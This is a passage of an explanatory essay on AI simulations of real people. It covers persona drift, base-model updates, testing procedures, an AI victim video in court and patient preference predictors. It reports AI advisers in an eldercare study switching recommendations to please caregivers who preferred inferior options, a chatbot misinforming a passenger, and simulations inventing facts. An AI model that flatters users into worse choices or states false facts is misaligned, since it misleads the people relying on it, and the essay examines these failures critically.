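| Gemma 4 E4B | 32.1% | 6.4% |

More than half of the simulated people had the wrong values in their first two conversations, and few changed much afterwards. The demographic details seem to have contributed. When the researchers removed them for a smaller group of 82, the share with the right values at the start rose to 71% for GPT-4o and 68% for Gemini. Simulated people with a persuasive speaking style were also more likely to have the wrong values.

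The low drift figures offer only limited reassurance. Atif and colleagues compared the first two conversations with the whole history, which includes those two, so some of the change would have averaged out. Six conversations are also a small fraction of what Petra would have if she talked to the simulation every Sunday for a year. The models had only a short profile to work from, with none of the person's own words.

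Even so, a simulation that a family finds too easygoing after six months may have been that way from the start instead of drifting. Comparing its lines with what it said earlier won't reveal such an error. In Abdulhai and colleagues' open conversations, before the training, 99% of Llama's lines agreed with what it had said earlier, but only 62% agreed with the persona.

Memory can also introduce errors. If the program writes each summary from the previous one, mistakes accumulate. If each weekly rewrite garbles 1% of the facts that are still correct, about 41% of the facts (1 − 0.99⁵²) will be wrong after a year. A good safeguard is to regularly compare the summaries with the original conversations and repair any that disagree, as Lin and colleagues' system does.

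However, their persona description also includes beliefs and commitments that come up in conversation. A fictional character needs to remember what it has already said, but Irene's simulation shouldn't treat its own improvisations as her beliefs, so Owen keeps the saved chats separate from her records.

The user's habits change too. In the 14-day companion study, people's opening messages got about 3.4% shorter each day, or roughly a third shorter by the end, while their ratings of the chatbot's helpfulness rose slightly. Shorter messages may make a simulation depend more on what is in its memory.

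Only some of these experiments involved real people, which limits how much they can tell Owen about Irene.

| Study | Whom the models played | Length of the test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Luz de Araujo and colleagues | Fictional characters | Over 100 rounds |
| Lu and colleagues | The default assistant | Up to 15 turns |
| Leins and colleagues | Invented students | 28 messages |
| Abdulhai and colleagues | Invented patients, students and chat partners | Up to 60 turns |
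| Atif and colleagues | Real survey respondents, reduced to short profiles | About six conversations |
| Kim and colleagues | Real public figures, survey respondents and invented people | 50 turns and a retest |
| Merrill and Srivastava | Named judges, board members and councillors | One simulated meeting |

### When the base model changes

Companies replace models because of cost, safety or competition, and users of a simulation often have no say. Luka, which made the Mazurenko bot, later made the companion app Replika. In February 2023 Luka removed erotic role-play from Replika, and many users complained that their companion had become a different person. Luka restored the feature for existing users the following month. *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI*, by Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School, found that users who felt their companion's identity had been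 lost were more likely to mourn it and to value the new version less.

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. It restored the old model for paying users within days, after many of them protested, and retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026. *Mutual Wanting in Human–AI Interaction* (2025), which analyses users' reactions to GPT model changes, notes that researchers have paid little attention to keeping a persona the same through an update.

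These users were upset because a familiar character had changed, and there was no original person to compare it with. Petra could be just as upset by an update that made the simulation more like her mother. Owen should warn her before any change and let her try the new version first.

A service can also lose access to its model, as Project December did, or fail. StoryFile filed for bankruptcy protection in 2024, although its service was still available in mid-2026. A family that has only an account with such a company could suddenly lose the simulation. The family's contract should let them download the records, the persona prompt, the saved memories and any fine-tuned weights in a form that other software can read.

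Nobody seems to have published measurements of one real person's simulation on successive versions of a model. The claim that Claude Opus "killed Igor's voice" is the builder's impression and wasn't measured. Comparisons between different models do show how much the choice of model can matter.

In *The Story Shapes the Agent* (2026), models with various personas played three games. Each persona was scored on whether it kept a recognisable character across the games, and a score near or below zero meant that it behaved differently in each one. With the same prompt, the persona "confident and decisive" scored 0.73 on Llama but −0.15 on GPT-OSS. *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship* (2026) ran the same personas on GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. Several effects of the personas appeared on all three models, but the results of a task about a breakfast stop differed between them.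 The three set-ups also differed in other ways, so the model may not be the only cause of the differences.

A new model could also change a simulation's advice without changing its voice. *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026) gave two characters the same base model and asked each what to do about a colleague who keeps taking credit for the user's work. The characters sounded different, but both recommended a calm, direct conversation and suggested nearly the same words. The base model seems to have supplied most of the advice. If that also holds for Irene's simulation, Petra could get different advice in the same voice after an update, so Owen should repeat the dilemmas as well as the voice test.

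Some differences between models appear only after many exchanges. Ko and Geiping had models debate copies of themselves on 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. The models' replies started out similar, but each model gradually settled into its own patterns, whether or not the researchers assigned sides. Two base models might therefore give Petra the same first answer but very different answers an hour later.

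### A maintenance procedure

Owen needs a way to find out whether Irene's simulation has changed, what caused it, and whether the change made it less like her.

1. Archive everything needed to rebuild the simulation. This includes the records, the target specification, the persona prompt, the memory, the temperature and the exact version of each model. A LoRA works only with the base model it was trained on, so he should keep its training data too. He should also keep the letters as text, because a new embedding model can't use the old one's vectors.
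2. Fix a probe set. Owen can take 100 of the 150 questions Irene answered and hold the other 50 in reserve. He should add some of her dilemmas and a few events that never happened. Nobody should use the probes to correct the simulation, or it will learn the test.
3. Write some long conversations to use as tests, including one about practical help and one about grief. Leins and colleagues point out that a model may still answer direct questions in character after its behaviour in free conversation has changed. Someone who knew Irene should therefore read the replies, without knowing which version wrote them.
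4. Measure the noise by running the whole set five times on the first day. Keep every answer, because the company may withdraw the old model before Owen needs it for a comparison.
5. Repeat the test every three months and before each update. Use a copy of the simulation, so that the probes don't end up in its memory.
6. Score the answers twice, once against the first version's and once against Irene's.

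To find the cause of a change, Owen can vary one thing at a time.

| Conversation | Memory | Base model | What a change from the first version suggests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New | As at the start | Old | Chance, or an unannounced change by the company |
| Long | As at the start | Old | Drift within the conversation |
| New | Current | Old | Accumulated memory |
| New | As at the start | New | The new base model |

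He should then put the new model through a long conversation too, because of what Ko and Geiping found.

*SPASM* (Luo and Laban, 2026) automates part of this for prose answers. Luo and Laban asked simulated people about their worries, feelings and motives before a conversation and again at intervals during it. They scored drift as the distance between the vectors representing the first answer and each later one.

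The people were invented, and the method can misjudge whether two answers agree. "I always trusted the bank" and "I never trusted the bank" differ by one word, so their vectors may be close together, while the vectors for two different ways of saying yes may be far apart. Owen can use the measure to choose which answers to read, but he shouldn't rely on it for the score.

Suppose that Owen runs the 100 multiple-choice probes twice on the old version and gets the same answer to 90 of them. After an update, 78 answers match those from the first run. The standard errors of the two percentages are

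√(0.90 × 0.10 / 100) = 3.0 points and √(0.78 × 0.22 / 100) = 4.1 points.

Agreement has fallen by 12 points. If the two comparisons were independent, the standard error of that fall would be

√(3.0² + 4.1²) = 5.1 points.

The 95% margin is about twice that, so the real fall is probably between 2 and 22 points. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the measured fall.

Because both comparisons use the same 100 questions, Owen can also go through them one by one. Suppose that 5 answers changed only between the two old runs, 17 changed only after the update, and 5 changed both times. The standard error is then

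√(17 + 5 − 12²/100) / 100 = 4.5 points,

which narrows the range to between 3 and 21.

A rise in agreement among a simulation's repeated answers can also be a warning. By Brunet's long-run standard, a simulation should keep the right spread of answers, so one that suddenly gives the same answer 99% of the time has changed.

Owen should compare each update with the first version as well as the one before it. If five updates in a row each changed four answers in a hundred beyond the noise, he would probably miss every change, but together the updates could change 20 answers in a hundred.

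Owen also needs Irene's answers to tell whether the update made the simulation worse. The two updates below both leave 78 answers unchanged.

| | Update A | Update B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct before the update | 70 | 70 |
| Changed from wrong to right | 9 | 3 |
| Changed from right to wrong | 7 | 15 |
| Changed from one wrong answer to another | 6 | 4 |
| Correct after the update | 72 | 58 |

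Owen, whose approval Irene's record requires, could accept update A after checking which seven answers it got wrong. If one concerns the lake cottage, he may want to fix it before accepting the update. He should reject update B, or try to repair it with a better prompt and retest it on the 50 questions he held back.

### Freezing or updating

Irene can no longer change her mind, so there is a good case for freezing her simulation completely. The only sure way to do that is to run an open model on a computer the family controls, with the memory switched off or kept separate from her records. Then no company can change the model on its own schedule, and Petra's preferences can't alter the simulation. But the family has to maintain the computer, and the simulation will keep its original mistakes. It will also seem increasingly clumsy beside newer models, which may make better use of the same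 letters.

A reasonable compromise is to freeze the target specification and change everything else only for a stated reason. Owen could add a newly found letter or correct an error at any time. He would replace the base model only if the company withdrew it or a new one got clearly more of Irene's answers right. He should keep the old version for as long as he can, in case the new one turns out to have a problem.

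A simulation of a living person can become wrong by staying the same. If Mark Sewards changes his mind about a bill, an AI Mark that repeats last year's opinion has not drifted, but it misinforms his constituents. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their training treats identity as fixed and may penalise justified changes of view.

The best way to keep up with a living subject's views is to have him answer the probe set again once a year, and after anything that might have changed them. Some of his answers will differ by chance. If he usually repeats 85% of his answers after a month but only 70% after a year, the 15-point difference is a rough estimate of how much his views have changed. The builder should then update the simulation where the subject's new answers are clear, and ask him about any that are unclear.

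Lin and colleagues' system tries to keep up automatically, from what the user types. It combines its current estimate of a trait, μ, with each new observation, x:

new estimate = (μ/σ² + x/s²) / (1/σ² + 1/s²),

where σ² and s² are the uncertainties of the estimate and the observation, so clearer evidence counts for more. This works well for a trait that stays the same. But suppose that 20 equally clear observations put a man's interest in politics at 0.8 out of 1, and then he loses interest. Five new observations of 0.3 bring the estimate down only to (20 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.3)/25, or 0.70. A system that gave more weight to recent evidence would catch up sooner, but it would also overreact to a bad week.

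A builder could instead tell the simulation about an event, such as a divorce, and let the model work out its effects. *Do AI Personas Grow?* (2026) found that with no event, personality scores changed by 0.03 to 0.08 on a retest, depending on the model. After a life event and some reflection on it, they changed by 0.10 for GPT-5.5 and 0.24 for InternLM3-8B. Because the size of the change depends heavily on the base model, it is a poor guide to how a divorce affected a particular person. *Emergi-PersonaOS* (2026) adds that earlier research found such changes to be biased in direction and too similar from person to person.

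*Emergi-PersonaOS* also recommends recording the evidence for each long-term change and when it took effect. These records are especially useful after the subject dies, because nobody can ask him whether a new answer reflects a real change of mind. The steward should keep the last version the subject checked, with its date and his final answers to the probe set, and measure all later drift against that version.

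## When the simulation may speak for the person

Even if a simulation does well on tests, its steward has to decide what people may use its words for. Under Irene's record, her family may use the simulation for stories and company, but it may not speak for her in a court or hospital. A mistake about her swimming teacher may leave Petra with a false memory, but if a doctor stops someone's treatment because of a wrong answer, nobody can undo the harm.

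Hurshman and colleagues, whom Spitale and Germani cite, argue that the risks of a simulation and the safeguards it needs depend on how it is used. The uses below are ordered roughly by how much harm an error would do, from least to most.

| Use | What an error can do | Fidelity evidence needed | Has a simulation supplied it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Private remembrance | Give a relative a false memory | Facts that match the records, and a voice that acquaintances accept | In part: some voices come close, but invented facts persist |
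| Education | Mislead people who never met the subject | A dated source for every position | Only by quoting, as Fredbot does |
| Published statement | Misrepresent the subject in public | The subject's approval of the text | Yes for a living subject who reads it first, no for a dead one |
| Acting as a delegate | Commit a living person to something | Few serious errors on the same kind of task | Survey and chat tests don't measure this |
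| Evidence in court | Lengthen a prison sentence | Proof that the subject held the view, and a way to challenge it | No |
| Medical decision | End a life, or prolong it against the patient's wishes | Better accuracy than relatives on treatment choices | Only related experiments, described below |

If Frank's grandson took the simulation of Frank to school, thirty pupils who had never met Frank would hear its answers and be unable to correct them. The teacher should show the class the letter each answer is based on and skip questions the letters don't cover. A convincing voice wouldn't protect the pupils from wrong answers, since even experts on Daniel Dennett picked a machine's answer over his about half the time.

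If a living person approves the text of a published statement, it hardly matters how closely the simulation matches her, because her approval makes the words hers. A dead person can't give that approval. Spitale and Germani describe how the Chinese company SenseTime had a digital clone of its founder, Tang Xiao'ou, give a speech months after he died. SenseTime had an interest in what its founder appeared to think of it, and it could have played an old recording or had a colleague speak about him instead.

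### Acting for a living person

A delegate is a simulation that acts for a living person, for instance by answering her email. Brunet defines it as a short-lived partial clone with one task. It starts with only the part of her knowledge that the task requires, and it ends by sending her a report. The report has to be short enough for her to read, so it leaves out most of what happened.

The person who deploys a delegate should answer for what it says, because she chose to use it, benefits from it, and can restrict it. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada responsible for its website chatbot and ordered it to compensate a passenger whom the chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The airline had argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. That chatbot didn't simulate anyone, and a small-claims decision doesn't bind other courts, but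 the reasoning applies at least as well to a simulation that uses someone's name. The supplier should share the blame if it changed the model without notice or ignored a limit the customer had set.

Since March 2025, the Arizona Supreme Court has announced its decisions in videos presented by AI avatars, which don't copy any real person. Phoenix New Times reports that Justice Timmer uses ChatGPT to turn an opinion into a script at an eighth-grade reading level. She edits the script and sends it to the other justices, who may change it before they approve it, and then a member of staff makes the video. The justices remain responsible for what the avatars say because they have read the whole script beforehand. AI Mark, however, answered constituents immediately, so Mark Sewards's office could only review its statements afterwards.

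People also need to know that they are dealing with a delegate. In 2025 Jerome Dewald, who was representing himself in a New York appeals court, presented his argument through an AI avatar without telling the judges. They rejected the avatar and objected to being misled, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

Checking every message would defeat the purpose of most delegates. A person should check a message first when

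p × L > c,

where p is the chance of a serious error, L the loss it would cause and c the cost of checking. Suppose that Owen lets a delegate handle his email while he is away, and that checking a message costs him 50p worth of time. If 2% of its replies about meetings are wrong and each mistake costs him £10, the expected loss is 20p, so he can let those replies go. A promise to lend someone £2,000 has an expected loss of £40 at the same error rate, so he should approve it himself. He should count losses to other people too, since they never agreed to take the risk.

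To estimate p, Owen can have the delegate draft replies for a month while he writes the real ones. If 300 drafts about meetings contain no serious error, the true rate is probably below 3/300, or 1%. That figure applies only to meetings. Brunet recommends also testing a clone on unfamiliar situations and comparing its errors with the person's own variability. Owen, for example, sometimes double-books himself.

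His instructions could fit in a paragraph. For two weeks, the delegate may move meetings and answer questions that his earlier emails settle. It must identify itself as software in its first line. It may not promise money, give opinions about people or discuss Irene's family. It holds everything else until he returns. On the last day it stops and leaves him a one-page report and the complete log.

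### The Pelkey video

Gabriel Horcasitas shot Christopher Pelkey, who was 37 and unarmed, at a stoplight in Chandler, Arizona, in November 2021. A jury convicted Horcasitas of manslaughter. At the sentencing in May 2025, nine relatives and friends described their loss, and then the family played an AI-generated video of Pelkey forgiving Horcasitas.

Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, wrote the script, and AI supplied his face and voice. She told Gault (2026), in *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge*, that AI hadn't generated any of the words and that she had meant to sway the judge. The figure first said it was a version of Pelkey recreated through AI. It later called the video a true representation of who he was and told Horcasitas that in another life they could probably have been friends.

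The judge, Todd Lang, said "I loved that AI", called it genuine and spoke of Pelkey's "obvious forgiveness". He also told the family, who had demanded the maximum sentence, that "you allowed Chris to speak from his heart as you saw it", according to PetaPixel's *Slain Man’s AI-Generated Avatar Delivered a First-of-its-Kind Victim Statement in Court* (2025). The words "as you saw it" suggest that Lang knew he was hearing the family's view, but he still treated the forgiveness as Pelkey's. Prosecutors had asked for 9 years and the defence for 7, and Lang imposed the maximum of 10.5.

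On 30 September 2026 the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the conviction but threw out the sentence. Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026) quotes the opinion at length. The state had argued that the video was reliable because Pelkey and his sister were close, and because it agreed with a statement Pelkey had written, which his brother read in court. The judges replied that the video came from "the imaginings of the victim's sister". In their view, it erased the "interpretive distance" between what the family believed Pelkey would have said and his own voice. "No disclaimer could cure that error," they wrote. They did not object to the genuine footage of Pelkey in the video.

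The opinion is less clear about what harm the video did. The video expressed forgiveness and contained no request for a particular sentence, yet Lang imposed a longer sentence than prosecutors had requested. The judges acknowledged that the record didn't show exactly how the video had affected him, but they had no doubt that it had. Perhaps it made the loss more vivid. Wales says Lang spoke for about half an hour and mentioned the video once, though the opinion quotes several references to it.

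Wales also argues that families should have every chance to convey a whole life in a two-hour hearing, and notes that courts took years to accept photographs, though a photograph records something that happened. In May 2025, Simple Justice's *Using AI, Judge Considers Dead Victim Impact (Update)* (2025) asked why the family couldn't have told the court in their own voices what they thought Pelkey would have said. Wales is now prepared to do almost that by reading the script aloud at the new hearing. The same judge will preside, but the hearing had no firm date in early October. A lawyer has warned the family that using AI again could lead to another appeal, according to an Associated Press report in The Akron Legal News.

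Wales wrote the words, so the court didn't have to consider a simulation that composes its own. A language model trained on Pelkey's messages would predict what he would say instead of relying on his sister's imagination, but the judge would still hear the prediction in Pelkey's voice, as if he had said it. The defence also complained that it had no real chance to rebut the video. Letting lawyers question a simulation wouldn't solve this, because its answers would only be more predictions, which are weaker evidence than the statement Pelkey wrote himself.

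### Predicting what a patient would choose

When patients can't communicate, someone else, often a close relative, usually has to decide for them. In many places this surrogate must use substituted judgment, which means choosing what the patient would have chosen. An advance directive would help, but most people don't write one, and existing directives often don't cover the situation, as *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* notes.

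Relatives are not very good at predicting a patient's treatment choices. In a 2006 review, David Shalowitz and colleagues combined 16 studies in which patients said which treatments they would want in hypothetical situations and their surrogates tried to predict the answers. The surrogates were right 68% of the time. They did no better when the patient had chosen them or had discussed treatment with them beforehand. Many surrogates also find the responsibility very stressful.

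In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* explains, researchers would survey many people about their backgrounds, values and treatment preferences. A statistical model would then use characteristics such as age, education and religion to estimate what an incapacitated patient would probably want. Critics objected that a decision about one patient should depend on her own values, not on what people like her tend to want.

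Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) responded to this objection in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* by proposing a version based on a language model. Developers would fine-tune it on material from the patient's own life, such as her social media posts. A doctor would describe her condition and the available treatments, and the model would estimate which treatment she would choose. Earp and colleagues expect it to be more accurate about individuals than the survey method and to reflect the patient's own reasons. They argue from other AI research that it is feasible, but they didn't build a predictor and test it on patients.

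### Objections to the predictor

One objection is that even if a model correctly predicts that a woman would refuse a ventilator, she hasn't refused it. The same is true when relatives decide for her, because substituted judgment already relies on a guess about what she would choose. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates the factual question of what the patient would have chosen from the moral claim that others should act on it. A predictor can help only with the factual question. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, one of Earp's co-authors, told Kusterbeck that surrogates and doctors can consult the prediction and give it some weight. That is a reasonable reply, although an exhausted daughter who sees "82% likely to refuse" may rely on it almost entirely.

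The daughter may also persuade the model to agree with her. *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (2026) tested AI advisers on 112 eldercare cases. By the fifth turn, the advisers had switched their recommendation in 15.2% of conversations under neutral conditions, but in 44.7% when the caregiver preferred an inferior option. The advisers weren't simulating patients, but a simulated patient could change its answer in the same way, and the daughter would then hear her own opinion in her mother's voice. A doctor should ask the question in neutral terms before any relative talks to the simulation.

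Reasons matter as well. If a patient once refused surgery because she wanted to attend a wedding, her refusal is weak evidence of what she would want now. Earp and colleagues hope that a personalised model would learn such reasons, but models given people's reasons don't always predict better. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization* (2026) asked people how to prioritise patients for heart transplants and gave language models their written explanations. None of the models predicted their choices better than a simple weighted sum of factors such as life years gained. A simulation can also make the right choice for the wrong reason, as the tests of Irene's values showed, and it can explain a wrong choice as fluently as a right one.

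The base model's own preferences may also affect the simulation's answers. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) gave medical cases to several models and scored how aggressive their recommended treatments were. In a cardiology case, GPT-5.2 scored 4.0 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 2.0. Statements of the patient's values shifted the recommendations, but a family could still get different advice from a different model.

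Finally, the records may be out of date. A healthy woman of 50 who writes that she would rather die than use a wheelchair may feel differently at 70, when she is using one. Advance directives and relatives' memories go out of date too, and a model could give recent records more weight. But neither they nor a model can establish whether illness has changed what she wants, the problem Spitale and Germani raised about Pelkey.

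Defenders reply that the alternative is also poor. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* points out that these decisions are hardest when no treatment is medically best and the choice depends on the patient's values, so doctors can't just rely on their own judgment. That is a good argument for testing predictors. *Patient preference predictors revisited* (2025) argues that researchers are instead competing to build more complex models, and that these models must be clinically relevant.

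The experiments on heart transplants, model aggressiveness and caregivers are relevant to the proposal, but none tested a simulation built from one patient's records against that patient's own treatment choices. To test this directly, researchers could ask living patients which treatments they would choose, then compare how accurately the simulation, the patients' relatives and the most common choice predict their answers. If relatives are right 68% of the time and the simulation 75%, the test would need roughly 650 independent predictions from each to detect the difference reliably.

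### Why 80% on past choices says little

Margaret Lowe, a fictional example, is 71 and has had a severe stroke. She can't communicate, and her doctors want to know whether to keep her on a breathing machine through an opening in her neck. If they do, she would probably survive but need full-time care. Her daughter Helen has a simulation built from twenty years of Margaret's emails. In a test, it got 80 of 100 held-out choices right.

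The simulation's 80%, compared with 68% for the surrogates in the 2006 review, doesn't show that it would predict Helen's mother's wishes better than a relative would. The surrogates were predicting treatment choices, and most of the simulation's questions were about other things.

| Kind of choice | Questions | Simulation right | Most common answer right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Food, travel and money | 70 | 60 | 55 |
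| Family and friends | 20 | 15 | 14 |
| Routine health care | 10 | 5 | 6 |
| Long-term life support | 0 | – | – |
| All | 100 | 80 | 75 |

Always giving the most common answer scores 75%, so the simulation is only five points better. In the surveys that Ahn and colleagues analysed, a similar baseline beat the simulations. On routine health care the simulation was right five times out of ten, so its true accuracy there could be anywhere from about 24% to 76%.

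The overall score is an average of its accuracy on each kind of choice, weighted by how often that kind came up:

0.70 × 86% + 0.20 × 75% + 0.10 × 50% + 0 × a = 80%.

Here, a is its accuracy on questions about life support. Because a is multiplied by zero, it could be 0% or 100% and the total would still be 80%. Another thousand emails about holidays would make the 80% estimate more precise but provide no information about a.

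The simulation could still extrapolate from what Margaret valued. She cancelled a cruise when her doctor told her she would need a wheelchair, she refused a stairlift, and she complained whenever Helen fussed. Perhaps she thought dependence was worse than death, or perhaps she was proud about small things but would have put up with almost anything to see her grandchildren grow up. Both explanations fit all three examples, but they imply opposite decisions about the breathing machine. The simulation's choice between them may depend on its base model, and it could write a moving letter in Margaret's voice for either.

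Helen can use the archive without asking the simulation to choose. She can search it for the emails her mother wrote when a friend went into a nursing home, read them with their dates, and show them to the doctors. She can also ask whether the doctors could continue the treatment for a fixed period and then review it, since they can stop the machine later but can't reverse a death.

*From inferring preferences to enabling choice* favours digital tools that help people make such choices for themselves while they are still well enough. Margaret could have answered twenty questions about life support each year, given her reasons, and named Helen to decide whatever the answers didn't cover.
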